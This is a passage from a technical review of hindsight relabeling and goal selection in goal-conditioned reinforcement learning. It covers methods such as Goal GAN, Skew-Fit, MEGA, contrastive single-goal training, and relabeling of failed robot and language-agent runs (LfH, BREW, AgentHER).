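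An agent that refuses every goal never pursues an impossible one, so the rate of wrong rejections matters just as much. In *VLN-NF*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2026) address this with a test in which an agent looks for an object in a building. Each instruction has a counterpart with the same starting point and room but an object that isn't there. The agent can answer "not found", but its score also depends on reaching the room and searching enough of it. Otherwise, an agent could score well on the impossible half by giving up immediately. They found that simply adding the "not found" option to an agent trained by imitation could make it give up too early.

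For a HER agent without a stop action, the true value of an impossible goal is exactly 0 with a reward of 1 for success, or −50 with a reward of −1 per step and γ = 0.98. The tester can check the critic simply by comparing its estimate with this number, without running any episodes. Using the estimate to decide whether to reject a goal is harder, because distant goals also have low values. At γ = 0.98, rejecting every goal with a value below 0.2 would reject reachable goals more than 80 steps away, even if the critic estimated their values perfectly.

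A test should also record what the agent does, because a failed attempt can still have consequences. *ConflictVLA-Bench* (2026) gives robot policies 2,826 tasks whose instructions contradict themselves, conflict with the scene or ask for something physically impossible. The policies often kept approaching the object from the original task, even when they failed to complete that task. In SwordShieldMonster, an agent that keeps heading for a state it cannot reach might pick up the other item or walk into lava. A test that records only failure would not distinguish those outcomes from standing still.

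## Widening the set of goals achieved during training

An agent that has never achieved a reachable goal usually needs new experience. Its policy determines which states it visits, relabeling turns those states into training goals, and training on them produces the next policy. This loop can widen the set of achieved goals by itself, but it can also stall, and the agent then keeps practicing the same few goals.

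### When the loop expands and when it stalls

Suppose a goal lies at the end of a corridor 20 steps long. At each step, one of four actions moves the agent forward and the other three end the episode. An agent that acts at random reaches the end about once in a trillion episodes (4²⁰). An agent that can reliably return to the furthest cell it has reached needs one lucky action to get one cell further. That takes four attempts on average, so the whole corridor takes about 80 attempts, plus some practice to reach each new cell reliably.

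HER teaches the agent how to return to cells it has reached, but it doesn't command the agent to go there. When every commanded goal is the end of the corridor, what the agent learned about nearer cells helps only if the network generalizes from them to the end. Generalizing is easier when the commanded goals lie close to achieved ones. The agent then reaches slightly harder goals by accident, which advances the implicit curriculum.

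In *Maximum Entropy Gain Exploration for Long Horizon Multi-goal Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Pitis, Chan and colleagues attribute the stall to a lack of overlap between the goals an agent achieves and the goals its designer wants. They trained a HER agent to lift a box to various heights, and as the height increased, it could no longer learn the task in a reasonable time. Their explanation also fits the original pick-and-place task, where adding targets on the table gave the two sets of goals some overlap.

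### What reweighting can change

One remedy is to give rare goals more weight. Suppose 90% of an agent's visited states are in region A, 10% are in region B, and none are in region C. Raising these probabilities to a power below 1, then rescaling them to add up to 100%, makes A and B more equal:

| Power | Region A | Region B | Region C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no change) | 90% | 10% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 25% | 0% |
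| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0% |

Region C stays at zero under any weighting, because the buffer contains no states from C to draw.

Reweighting can still help the agent discover C if it changes how often the agent is told to go to each goal. Suppose that exploring around B leads to C in 1% of episodes, while exploring around A never does. If the agent goes where it is told, 1,000 episodes with the 90/10 split have a 63% chance of reaching C at least once. With the 50/50 split, the chance is over 99%.

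Reweighting only the training samples doesn't directly widen the set of goals the agent achieves, because the agent is still given the same goals to pursue. Pitis and colleagues tested a method of this kind, maximum entropy-based prioritization. With it, HER had some success on a hard pick-and-place task, probably because it helped the network generalize, but it didn't help in a maze where the goal was much further from the start.

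### Commanding goals of intermediate difficulty

Between 2017 and 2020, researchers developed several ways to choose which goals to give an agent during training. *Automatic Goal Generation for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Florensa, Held and colleagues, 2017) chose goals that the current policy reaches between 10% and 90% of the time, because the agent gets too little reward to learn from harder goals and has little left to learn from easier ones.

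Florensa and colleagues' method, Goal GAN, uses one network to generate goals and another to classify whether they are of intermediate difficulty. In each round, the policy trains on about 200 generated goals and 100 older ones, which keep it from forgetting. The algorithm then measures the success rate for each goal and uses the results to retrain both networks. A randomly initialized generator would produce mostly goals that the policy can't reach, so the generator is first trained on states that the initial policy visits.

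Goal GAN adds to the set of achieved goals by commanding goals slightly beyond those the agent has already reached. This works if a policy trained on some goals occasionally reaches nearby ones, which Florensa and colleagues state as an assumption. In a maze with several branches, average success over all reachable goals rose from 1.4% in the first round to 53% after 10 rounds and 98% after 100. With a four-legged robot, only about 20% of the commanded goals were in the intended range, but the agent still learned faster than it did with uniformly drawn goals.

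Measuring a goal's difficulty takes many attempts, so later methods estimate it. The version of Goal GAN in *Stein Variational Goal Generation for adaptive Exploration in Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses a network that predicts success. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a survey, describes training several value functions and looking for goals on which their estimates differ. The estimates tend to be similar for goals that the agent always or never reaches.

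### Commanding rare goals

When goals are camera images, a designer can't draw them at random, because random pixels almost never form a possible view. Reinforcement learning with imagined goals (RIG), introduced by Nair and colleagues in 2018, trains a generative model on images the robot has seen, then uses new images from the model as goals. These images may be new, but they mostly show common situations. In *Skew-Fit* (2019), Pong, Dalal and colleagues examined goals generated this way and found that the door was always closed and a puck the robot should push was often still at its starting point. RIG can therefore add achieved goals, but the robot tends to practice what it already does.

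To correct this tendency, Skew-Fit weights each visited state by its estimated density raised to a power α between −1 and 0. In the example with regions A and B, α = −0.5 gives the 75/25 split and α = −1 gives 50/50. The algorithm fits the next generative model to the reweighted states and draws new commands from that model.

Pong and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the commands converge to a uniform distribution over all valid states, even if the designer doesn't know which states are valid. This is consistent with the zero for region C because the proof assumes that every valid state already has some chance of being visited. Random actions have to provide the first visit. In the corridor, the chance of that visit starts at one in a trillion, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the agent will cover the space in a practical time. The proof also assumes unlimited samples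 in each round and a policy that reaches states at least as varied as its commands.

Skew-Fit nevertheless worked well on a physical robot learning to open a door from images. With RIG alone, the robot began to open the door only after five hours. With Skew-Fit, it sometimes succeeded after three hours and almost always after five and a half. In a simulated lifting task, Skew-Fit was the only method tested that substantially increased how often the arm picked up the object during training.

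Pitis and colleagues focus even more strongly on rare goals. Their method, MEGA, draws 100 previously achieved goals, discards those the critic considers too hard, and commands the one with the lowest estimated density. Once the agent arrives, it takes more random actions to find new goals nearby. *When to Go, and When to Explore* (2022) calls this last step post-exploration and identifies it as the main contribution of Go-Explore, an earlier algorithm.

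A second version, OMEGA, gradually switches to the goals the designer wants. It commands one of these with probability

1 / max(D − 3, 1)

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how poorly the achieved goals cover the wanted ones. If the achieved goals miss part of the wanted set entirely, D is infinite and the probability is 0. At D = 13 it is 10%, and at D = 4 or below it is 100%.

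Pitis and colleagues compared several rules for choosing commands, using the same learner for each. In a maze with a point-shaped agent, the agent reached the far corner in about 2,000 episodes with MEGA and OMEGA, while no other rule solved the task within a million steps. In a maze with a four-legged robot, the only other rule that worked was choosing commands of intermediate difficulty. With OMEGA, an agent also learned to stack two blocks without demonstrations. Each result averages only three runs, but the differences were large.

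Exploring in every direction is wasteful if the designer knows where the agent should end up. In *Exploration via Hindsight Goal Generation*, Ren, Dong and colleagues (2019) give the agent goals it has already achieved that are easy to reach and lead toward the desired ones. On a pushing task, these goals moved steadily toward the target area, while HER's relabeled goals stayed near the box's starting position for many rounds. But the method needs a meaningful measure of distance, and Pitis and colleagues warn that straight-line distance can lead an agent into a dead end.

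Matthews and colleagues (2026) use a much simpler rule in Craftax and command only goals the agent has already observed. When the agent achieves one, it receives another and continues from where it is, so it can explore beyond the first goal. On the full version of Craftax, every method they tested did significantly worse when the commands also included goals the agent had never observed.

### Commanding one hard goal

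A distant command isn't always useless. Liu, Tang and Eysenbach (2024), in *A Single Goal is All You Need*, trained agents with contrastive RL and commanded the same hard goal in every episode. The policy still trained on many relabeled goals. Three of the tasks used a simulated robot arm, and the fourth was a spiral maze. Random actions never solved any of the arm tasks in 600,000 episodes, but the agents did so much sooner:

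| Task | Average number of episodes before the first success |
|---|---|
| Put a lid on a box | 3,197 |
| Move a block to another bin | 9,329 |
| Reach the end of a spiral maze | 11,724 |
| Insert a peg into a hole | 15,895 |

The arm learned to move its hand, then to push objects, then to lift them, before its first success. Single-goal training clearly increases the number of goals the agent achieves, and it worked better than commanding a range of human-designed goals ordered from easy to hard.

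This depends heavily on the learning algorithm. Soft actor-critic with HER rarely reached the same goals. Contrastive RL also did much worse when one network processed the state, action and goal together, instead of comparing a vector for the state and action with a vector for the goal.

*Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues, 2025) explains how the vectors guide exploration. At first, the vectors for all states are similar to the goal's vector, and the policy moves toward the states whose vectors are most similar to it. After a failed episode, training makes the vectors of visited states less similar to the goal's, so the policy becomes more likely to move toward unvisited states. Once the agent succeeds, the vectors of states along its route become more similar to the goal's, and it repeats the route. The early phase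 resembles tabular learning with optimistic initial values.

They prove a version of the early phase under simplified conditions, including a fixed goal vector. The effect also appeared when they stored a vector for each state in a table, so it doesn't require a neural network. Storing a separate similarity score for each pair of states instead of vectors took about 100 times as many samples. In another test, they gave a patch of a maze the same vector as the goal. The agent often detoured to the patch even when it went on to reach the real goal.

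Commanding an impossible goal does not always make an agent explore everywhere. Bastankhah and colleagues' agent spread through all four rooms of a small maze when it was given an imaginary goal and its vectors were stored in a table. When Liu and colleagues gave a standard agent an impossible goal in a continuous maze, it headed toward the goal, got stuck and left many states unvisited.

### Training more goals on the same experience

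*MapGo* (2021) relabels transitions with goals that the agent might have achieved, according to a learned model of the environment. For a stored transition, the algorithm picks a later goal from the same episode. Starting from the real next state, it then simulates the current policy pursuing that goal, for up to 30 steps in most tasks. The goal the simulation ends on becomes the relabeled goal. As the policy improves, the same stored transition can receive more distant goals.

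This relabeling can train the agent on goals outside the visited states, but it adds no real achievements. A stored transition counts as a success for a predicted goal only if it ends close enough to that goal. The relabeling also doesn't remove hindsight bias, because the simulation starts from a next state that may have been reached by luck. At the fork, every simulation after a successful gamble would start at g.

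*MapGo* also trains the policy on short simulated episodes. On a task where a four-legged robot had to reach varied positions, the full method succeeded 95% of the time after 200,000 steps, compared with about 40% for OMEGA. Simulated episodes alone did almost as well as the full method, so most of the gain came from them. Relabeling with predicted goals still beat HER when tested without simulated episodes. On a pushing task, the model failed to learn the environment, probably because a small movement can break the contact between arm and object and abruptly change what happens next.

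All-goals training uses only real transitions, and the update itself does not add to the goals the agent has achieved. After a billion steps on the 512 goals in Craftax, one of the combined systems that Matthews and colleagues tested could collect one piece of coal in 57% of attempts, two in 23%, and five in almost none. Its success rate was also about zero on many goals deeper in the game.

But all-goals training can widen the achieved set indirectly, because the agent can return on command to a goal it once reached by accident and explore further from there. A longer list of goals can also provide intermediate steps. Matthews and colleagues trained agents on random subsets of the list and found that agents tended to succeed more often at making a stone pickaxe when they had more other goals, even though an ordinary learner's average success over all goals fell.

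### Choosing a method

If the agent can still explore, the choice of method depends first on whether the goals it achieves overlap with the ones the user wants. If they do, HER with ordinary commands may be enough. If they don't, OMEGA is a good starting point when goals have a few meaningful dimensions, such as the position of an object, while Skew-Fit is better suited to images. For a single hard goal, contrastive RL with one command is worth trying first because it needs no separate method for choosing goals. For a fixed list of events, all-goals training works well with commands drawn from the events already observed.

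If the agent can't explore, choosing commands is pointless because it can't act on them. Reweighting, independent goals and all-goals training can still improve what the agent learns from the recorded states. A learned model could suggest goals outside those states, but its mistakes would remain if the dataset were fixed, whereas *MapGo*'s agents kept collecting real data that could correct them. The most dependable way to add a missing goal is to record new data that includes it.

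If trying new goals is dangerous, favoring rare ones can increase the danger. In the block-stacking task, MEGA began to select goal positions off the edge of the table after about five million steps, and its performance declined. A block on the floor was a rare outcome, so the rule favored it. Pitis and colleagues warn that agents choosing their own goals may choose unsafe ones.

A designer can restrict commands to an approved list, but the agent may still pass through dangerous states on the way to a safe goal or while exploring after it arrives. The designer therefore also needs to limit actions and states, and a simulator is a safer place for the first attempts. Bastankhah and colleagues instead gave every state in one room of a maze a vector opposite to the goal's. The agent avoided the room during training and testing, and found other routes. The researchers describe these results as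 preliminary, and their method requires the designer to know in advance which states are dangerous.

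## Relabeling instructions for robots and language models

Many agents take their goals as sentences. HER computes the relabeled goal from the state with φ, but no simple formula turns a video or a record of web clicks into an instruction. A person or a model has to describe what the agent did, and the description becomes the training instruction. Relabeling can therefore add an instruction to the goal support only if the agent did something that fulfills it and the describer mentions it.

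One outcome can fulfill many instructions, so the describer strongly influences which ones relabeling produces. *Distilling Internet-Scale Vision-Language Models into Embodied Agents* (2023) gives the example of "Lift a banana" and "Lift something yellow". If the describer always names the object, relabeling never produces an instruction about color.

### Early versions

Cideron, Seurin and colleagues (2019), in *HIGhER*, trained an agent to fetch objects identified by shade, size, color and type. Their describer was a neural network that learned from the agent's successes, where the correct instruction was known. After 1,000 successes, it began relabeling failures. The agent then did nearly as well as one with a perfect describer, although the learned describer's accuracy never exceeded 78%. In another test, the researchers changed each attribute in a description with 50% probability, which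 leaves about 6% of descriptions fully correct. The agent still reached 80% of the performance it had with perfect descriptions. These errors were random and partly averaged out, so a describer that keeps making the same mistake would probably do more harm.

In *The Wisdom of Hindsight Makes Language Models Better Instruction Followers* (2023), Zhang, Liu and colleagues applied hindsight relabeling to language models, which they say had not been done before. They relabeled wrong answers with the instruction "Generate a wrong answer to this problem" and trained the model on both right and wrong answers. The model averaged 68% success on 12 reasoning tasks, compared with 56% when trained to imitate only correct answers and 35% when trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The new instruction helps the model tell right answers from wrong ones, but it doesn't identify a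 problem that the wrong answer would solve.

### A cup that lands on the table

Suppose a robot is told to "put the cup on the shelf", but the cup slips from its gripper on the way and lands upright on the table. The describer writes "put the cup on the table", and training treats the run as a success for the new instruction.

Suppose a robot makes the same movements in 100 attempts, and in 20 of them the cup slips and lands on a table. If only those 20 runs are relabeled "put the cup on the table", every example of that instruction is a success. Hindsight bias then leads the robot to learn that the movements put cups on tables, although they do so only 20% of the time. The word "put" is also misleading because the cup fell. "Drop the cup on the table" would be a more accurate label.

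The robot learns very little about putting the cup on the shelf. It practices grasping and lifting, which that task also requires, but it sees no example of the cup reaching the shelf. If training keeps the original instruction, the robot can learn that these movements fail, but not which movements would succeed.

The new instruction doesn't contain the word "shelf", so the relabeled run doesn't directly train the robot's response to it. The word mostly keeps the meaning it had from earlier training. If the data include the run twice, as a success for "table" and a failure for "shelf", the robot can learn from the contrast that the two words call for different behavior. The describer could also have written "move the cup toward the shelf", which is true of the run and would have trained the robot's response to "shelf".

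### A robot that trains on what its failures accomplished

In *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) relabel the failures of vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They build on GRPO, an algorithm that has the model attempt the same instruction several times and reinforces the actions in attempts that do better than the group's average. If every attempt fails, none is better than average, so the model learns nothing from them.

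Their method, LfH (Learning from Hindsight), relabels groups with a success rate below 80%:

1. Pick a failed attempt at random and show its video to a vision-language model, along with a list of the objects in the scene.
2. Have the model write an instruction for what the robot did, or "Nothing" if the robot touched no object.
3. Ask the model whether each attempt in the group fulfilled the new instruction. "Yes" earns a reward of 1, "no" earns 0 and "unsure" earns 0.5.
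4. Train on the group under both the original instruction and the new one.

The third step limits the effect of luck, because attempts in which the cup didn't slip now count as failures for "put the cup on the table". For example, in a group of eight attempts, each might have a 20% chance of a slip. If the instruction came from an attempt in which the cup slipped, that attempt always counts as a success, while the other seven each have a 20% chance. The average success rate is then (1 + 7 · 0.2)/8 = 30%, which is above the true 20% but much closer to it than 100%. GRPO also compares attempts with their group's average, so the updates from lucky and unlucky attempts with the same movements largely cancel out.

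LfH also weights actions by how likely they are under the new instruction compared with the old one, but weights based only on action probabilities can't correct for luck. Xu and colleagues report no test in which chance decides the outcome, so it is unknown how often LfH trains an agent to repeat actions that worked only by luck.

The initial policy never completed the simulated task "close the microwave", and training with GRPO alone left success at 0%. With LfH, the robot trained on new instructions such as "Pull the microwave door open". It reached 60% success after 60 training steps and eventually 94%. When Xu and colleagues shuffled the new instructions among groups but left the movements and rewards unchanged, success fell to 0%, so the benefit depended on matching the instructions to the behavior.

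Another test of LfH used 40 simulated tasks whose instructions differed from those in the robot's demonstrations. LfH needed about a fifth as many attempts as GRPO to reach the level at which GRPO stopped improving. On one group of ten tasks, success after 20 training steps was 29.1% with LfH, 22.8% with GRPO and 1.5% with an adaptation of the 2023 imitation method.

A physical robot arm was tested on putting a green container in a bowl, after training on 20 demonstrations of each of nine other tasks. At first it never succeeded, and it often grasped the tape regardless of the instruction. After 160 attempts, it succeeded 56% of the time with LfH and 22% with GRPO. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

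The original instruction stays in training, but it contributes no learning signal until an attempt succeeds. The robot's first success at closing the microwave must therefore have come from practice on other instructions, combined with random variation in its movements. This is good evidence that relabeling can help with an instruction the agent has never fulfilled, at least when the new instructions involve the same objects and similar movements. The evidence for wider transfer is weaker. On eight instructions with unfamiliar tasks and scenes, LfH did better than GRPO on five, matched it on two and did worse on one.

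### When the description is wrong

A false description rewards the robot for something it didn't do. In one of Xu and colleagues' examples, the robot was told to put a wine bottle in a bowl, and the vision-language model described the robot as pouring the bottle's contents into the bowl. They don't report how often such errors occur. Removing the object list, the "Nothing" option or the "unsure" option each reduced LfH's gains, which suggests that limiting the descriptions the model can give helps.

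*CAST* (2025) measured the accuracy of hindsight descriptions for a navigation robot and found that only about 60% were correct. The model that wrote the descriptions recognized landmarks well but often misjudged how the robot had moved relative to them. For example, it wrote that the robot followed a path toward a building when the robot had left the path. Training on these descriptions, together with invented alternatives that were about 70% accurate, still improved the robot's ability to follow instructions.

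### A knowledge base built from failed runs

*Improving Language Agents through BREW* (Kirtania, Biyani and colleagues, 2025) uses relabeling without changing the agent's weights. In BREW, a language model studies an agent's runs and writes a knowledge base of recipes for the agent to consult on later tasks. When a run fails, a language model writes a new task that the same behavior would have solved. The agent then attempts this task from the beginning, and a grader judges the attempt. About half of these attempts succeed.

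The fresh attempt provides a check that HER lacks, because the old run influences the choice of task but doesn't determine whether the new attempt succeeds. If the old run reached its result through an accident that happens 20% of the time, the new attempt would succeed only about 20% of the time. BREW could still turn a lucky success into a recipe. It also scores different versions of its recipes on other tasks and keeps the best, which may remove some bad advice. Kirtania and colleagues didn't measure how many recipes came from lucky runs.

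Tasks that the agent never completed still contribute to the knowledge base, because BREW uses failed runs to record what doesn't work. Kirtania and colleagues report that relabeling raised the share of successful runs from half to about 66%, leaving about 33% as failures. They say the remaining failures "prevent overconfidence", but they didn't measure overconfidence or compare different shares of failures, so their results don't show whether keeping failures has this effect or whether a third is the right amount.

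The reported mix is also hard to reconcile with a 50% success rate. At that rate, successes would make up 75% of the runs if the new attempts replaced the failed ones, or 50% if the new attempts were added to the original runs.

Relabeling improved results on all three benchmarks, which test computer use (OSWorld), customer service with software tools (τ²-Bench) and spreadsheet editing:

| Benchmark | No knowledge base | BREW without relabeling | BREW with relabeling |
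|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld, agent using o3 | 53.3% | 56.8% | 61.7% |
| OSWorld, agent using GPT-5.2 | 63.0% | 65.8% | 68.3% |
| τ²-Bench | 56.6% | 59.1% | 62.5% |
| SpreadsheetBench | 44.3% | 46.8% | 48.5% |

However, relabeling also gave the agent more experience. On OSWorld, BREW learned from 20 training tasks, and relabeling added about ten more runs. Some of the improvement may come from the extra runs, regardless of their tasks. Running the agent on ten new tasks unrelated to its failures would separate the effect of extra runs from the effect of relabeling.

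### Conditions that disappear from the instruction

*AgentHER* (Ding, 2026) relabels agents' failed runs without repeating them. One language model writes the new instruction, and a second model checks it against the run. Human raters judged 5.9% of the accepted web-task instructions invalid when the system used one model and 2.9% when it used two. Without a minimum confidence score, they judged 15% invalid. Adding the relabeled runs to the training data raised a 7-billion-parameter model's success rate on 200 new web tasks from 17.8% to 26.5%.

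A valid instruction can still leave out what the agent failed to do. In one run, the user wanted an Italian restaurant in Hangzhou with a Michelin star, a vegan menu and late Sunday hours. The agent found a highly rated one with a vegan menu. The new instruction asked only for that and left out the Michelin star and the late hours, just as the shelf was left out in the cup example.

Another of Ding's examples appears to be wrong, although both models accepted it. On GitLab, a site for software projects, the agent had to list a user's open issues that had gone 30 days without an update. It found 11 open issues, 8 of them recent, and reported "8 open issues, all recent". By these numbers, it overlooked the three old issues the user wanted. The new instruction asks for all open issues, but the final report covers only eight, so the relabeled example treats the agent's reasoning mistake as a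 correct answer.

AgentHER discards runs with major reasoning errors, but a run without such errors can still succeed by luck. For example, a search that happened to return the right page counts as a full success. Ding doesn't report how often the relabeled runs would succeed if the agent repeated them.

The original instruction stays in training as a contrast. The model learns to prefer a run paired with the new instruction to the same run paired with the old one. Without this step, success fell by 2.5 percentage points. Ding also measured how much relabeling widened the range of instructions. Successful runs covered 11 of 18 task types and relabeled runs covered 14, leaving four types with no relabeled examples.

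In *Replay Failures as Successes*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) start with a language model's response that meets only some of a request's requirements for length, format or style. They delete the unmet requirements and count the response as a success for the shorter request. They also keep it as a failure for the original request, so the model can learn from the contrast. A requirement that no response ever meets therefore appears only in failures.

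### Arithmetic with the answer actually obtained

In arithmetic, a calculator can replace the describer. In the number puzzle Countdown, a model combines given numbers to reach a target. A model asked to make 31 from 3, 7 and 8 might write (7 − 3) · 8, which equals 32. Relabeling changes the target to 32, which makes the expression a correct solution. Even if the model guessed, the expression always equals 32, so there is no hindsight bias from random outcomes.

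The model's written reasoning can still be wrong. If it wrote "4 · 8 = 31", changing the target to 31 would reward a false statement. Checking each step would catch this, and having the model attempt the new target from the beginning would avoid reusing the faulty text. Even with these fixes, relabeling covers only targets the model has reached. If the model never writes an expression that equals 31, relabeling never produces a correct example for that target, even though 3 · 8 + 7 = 31.
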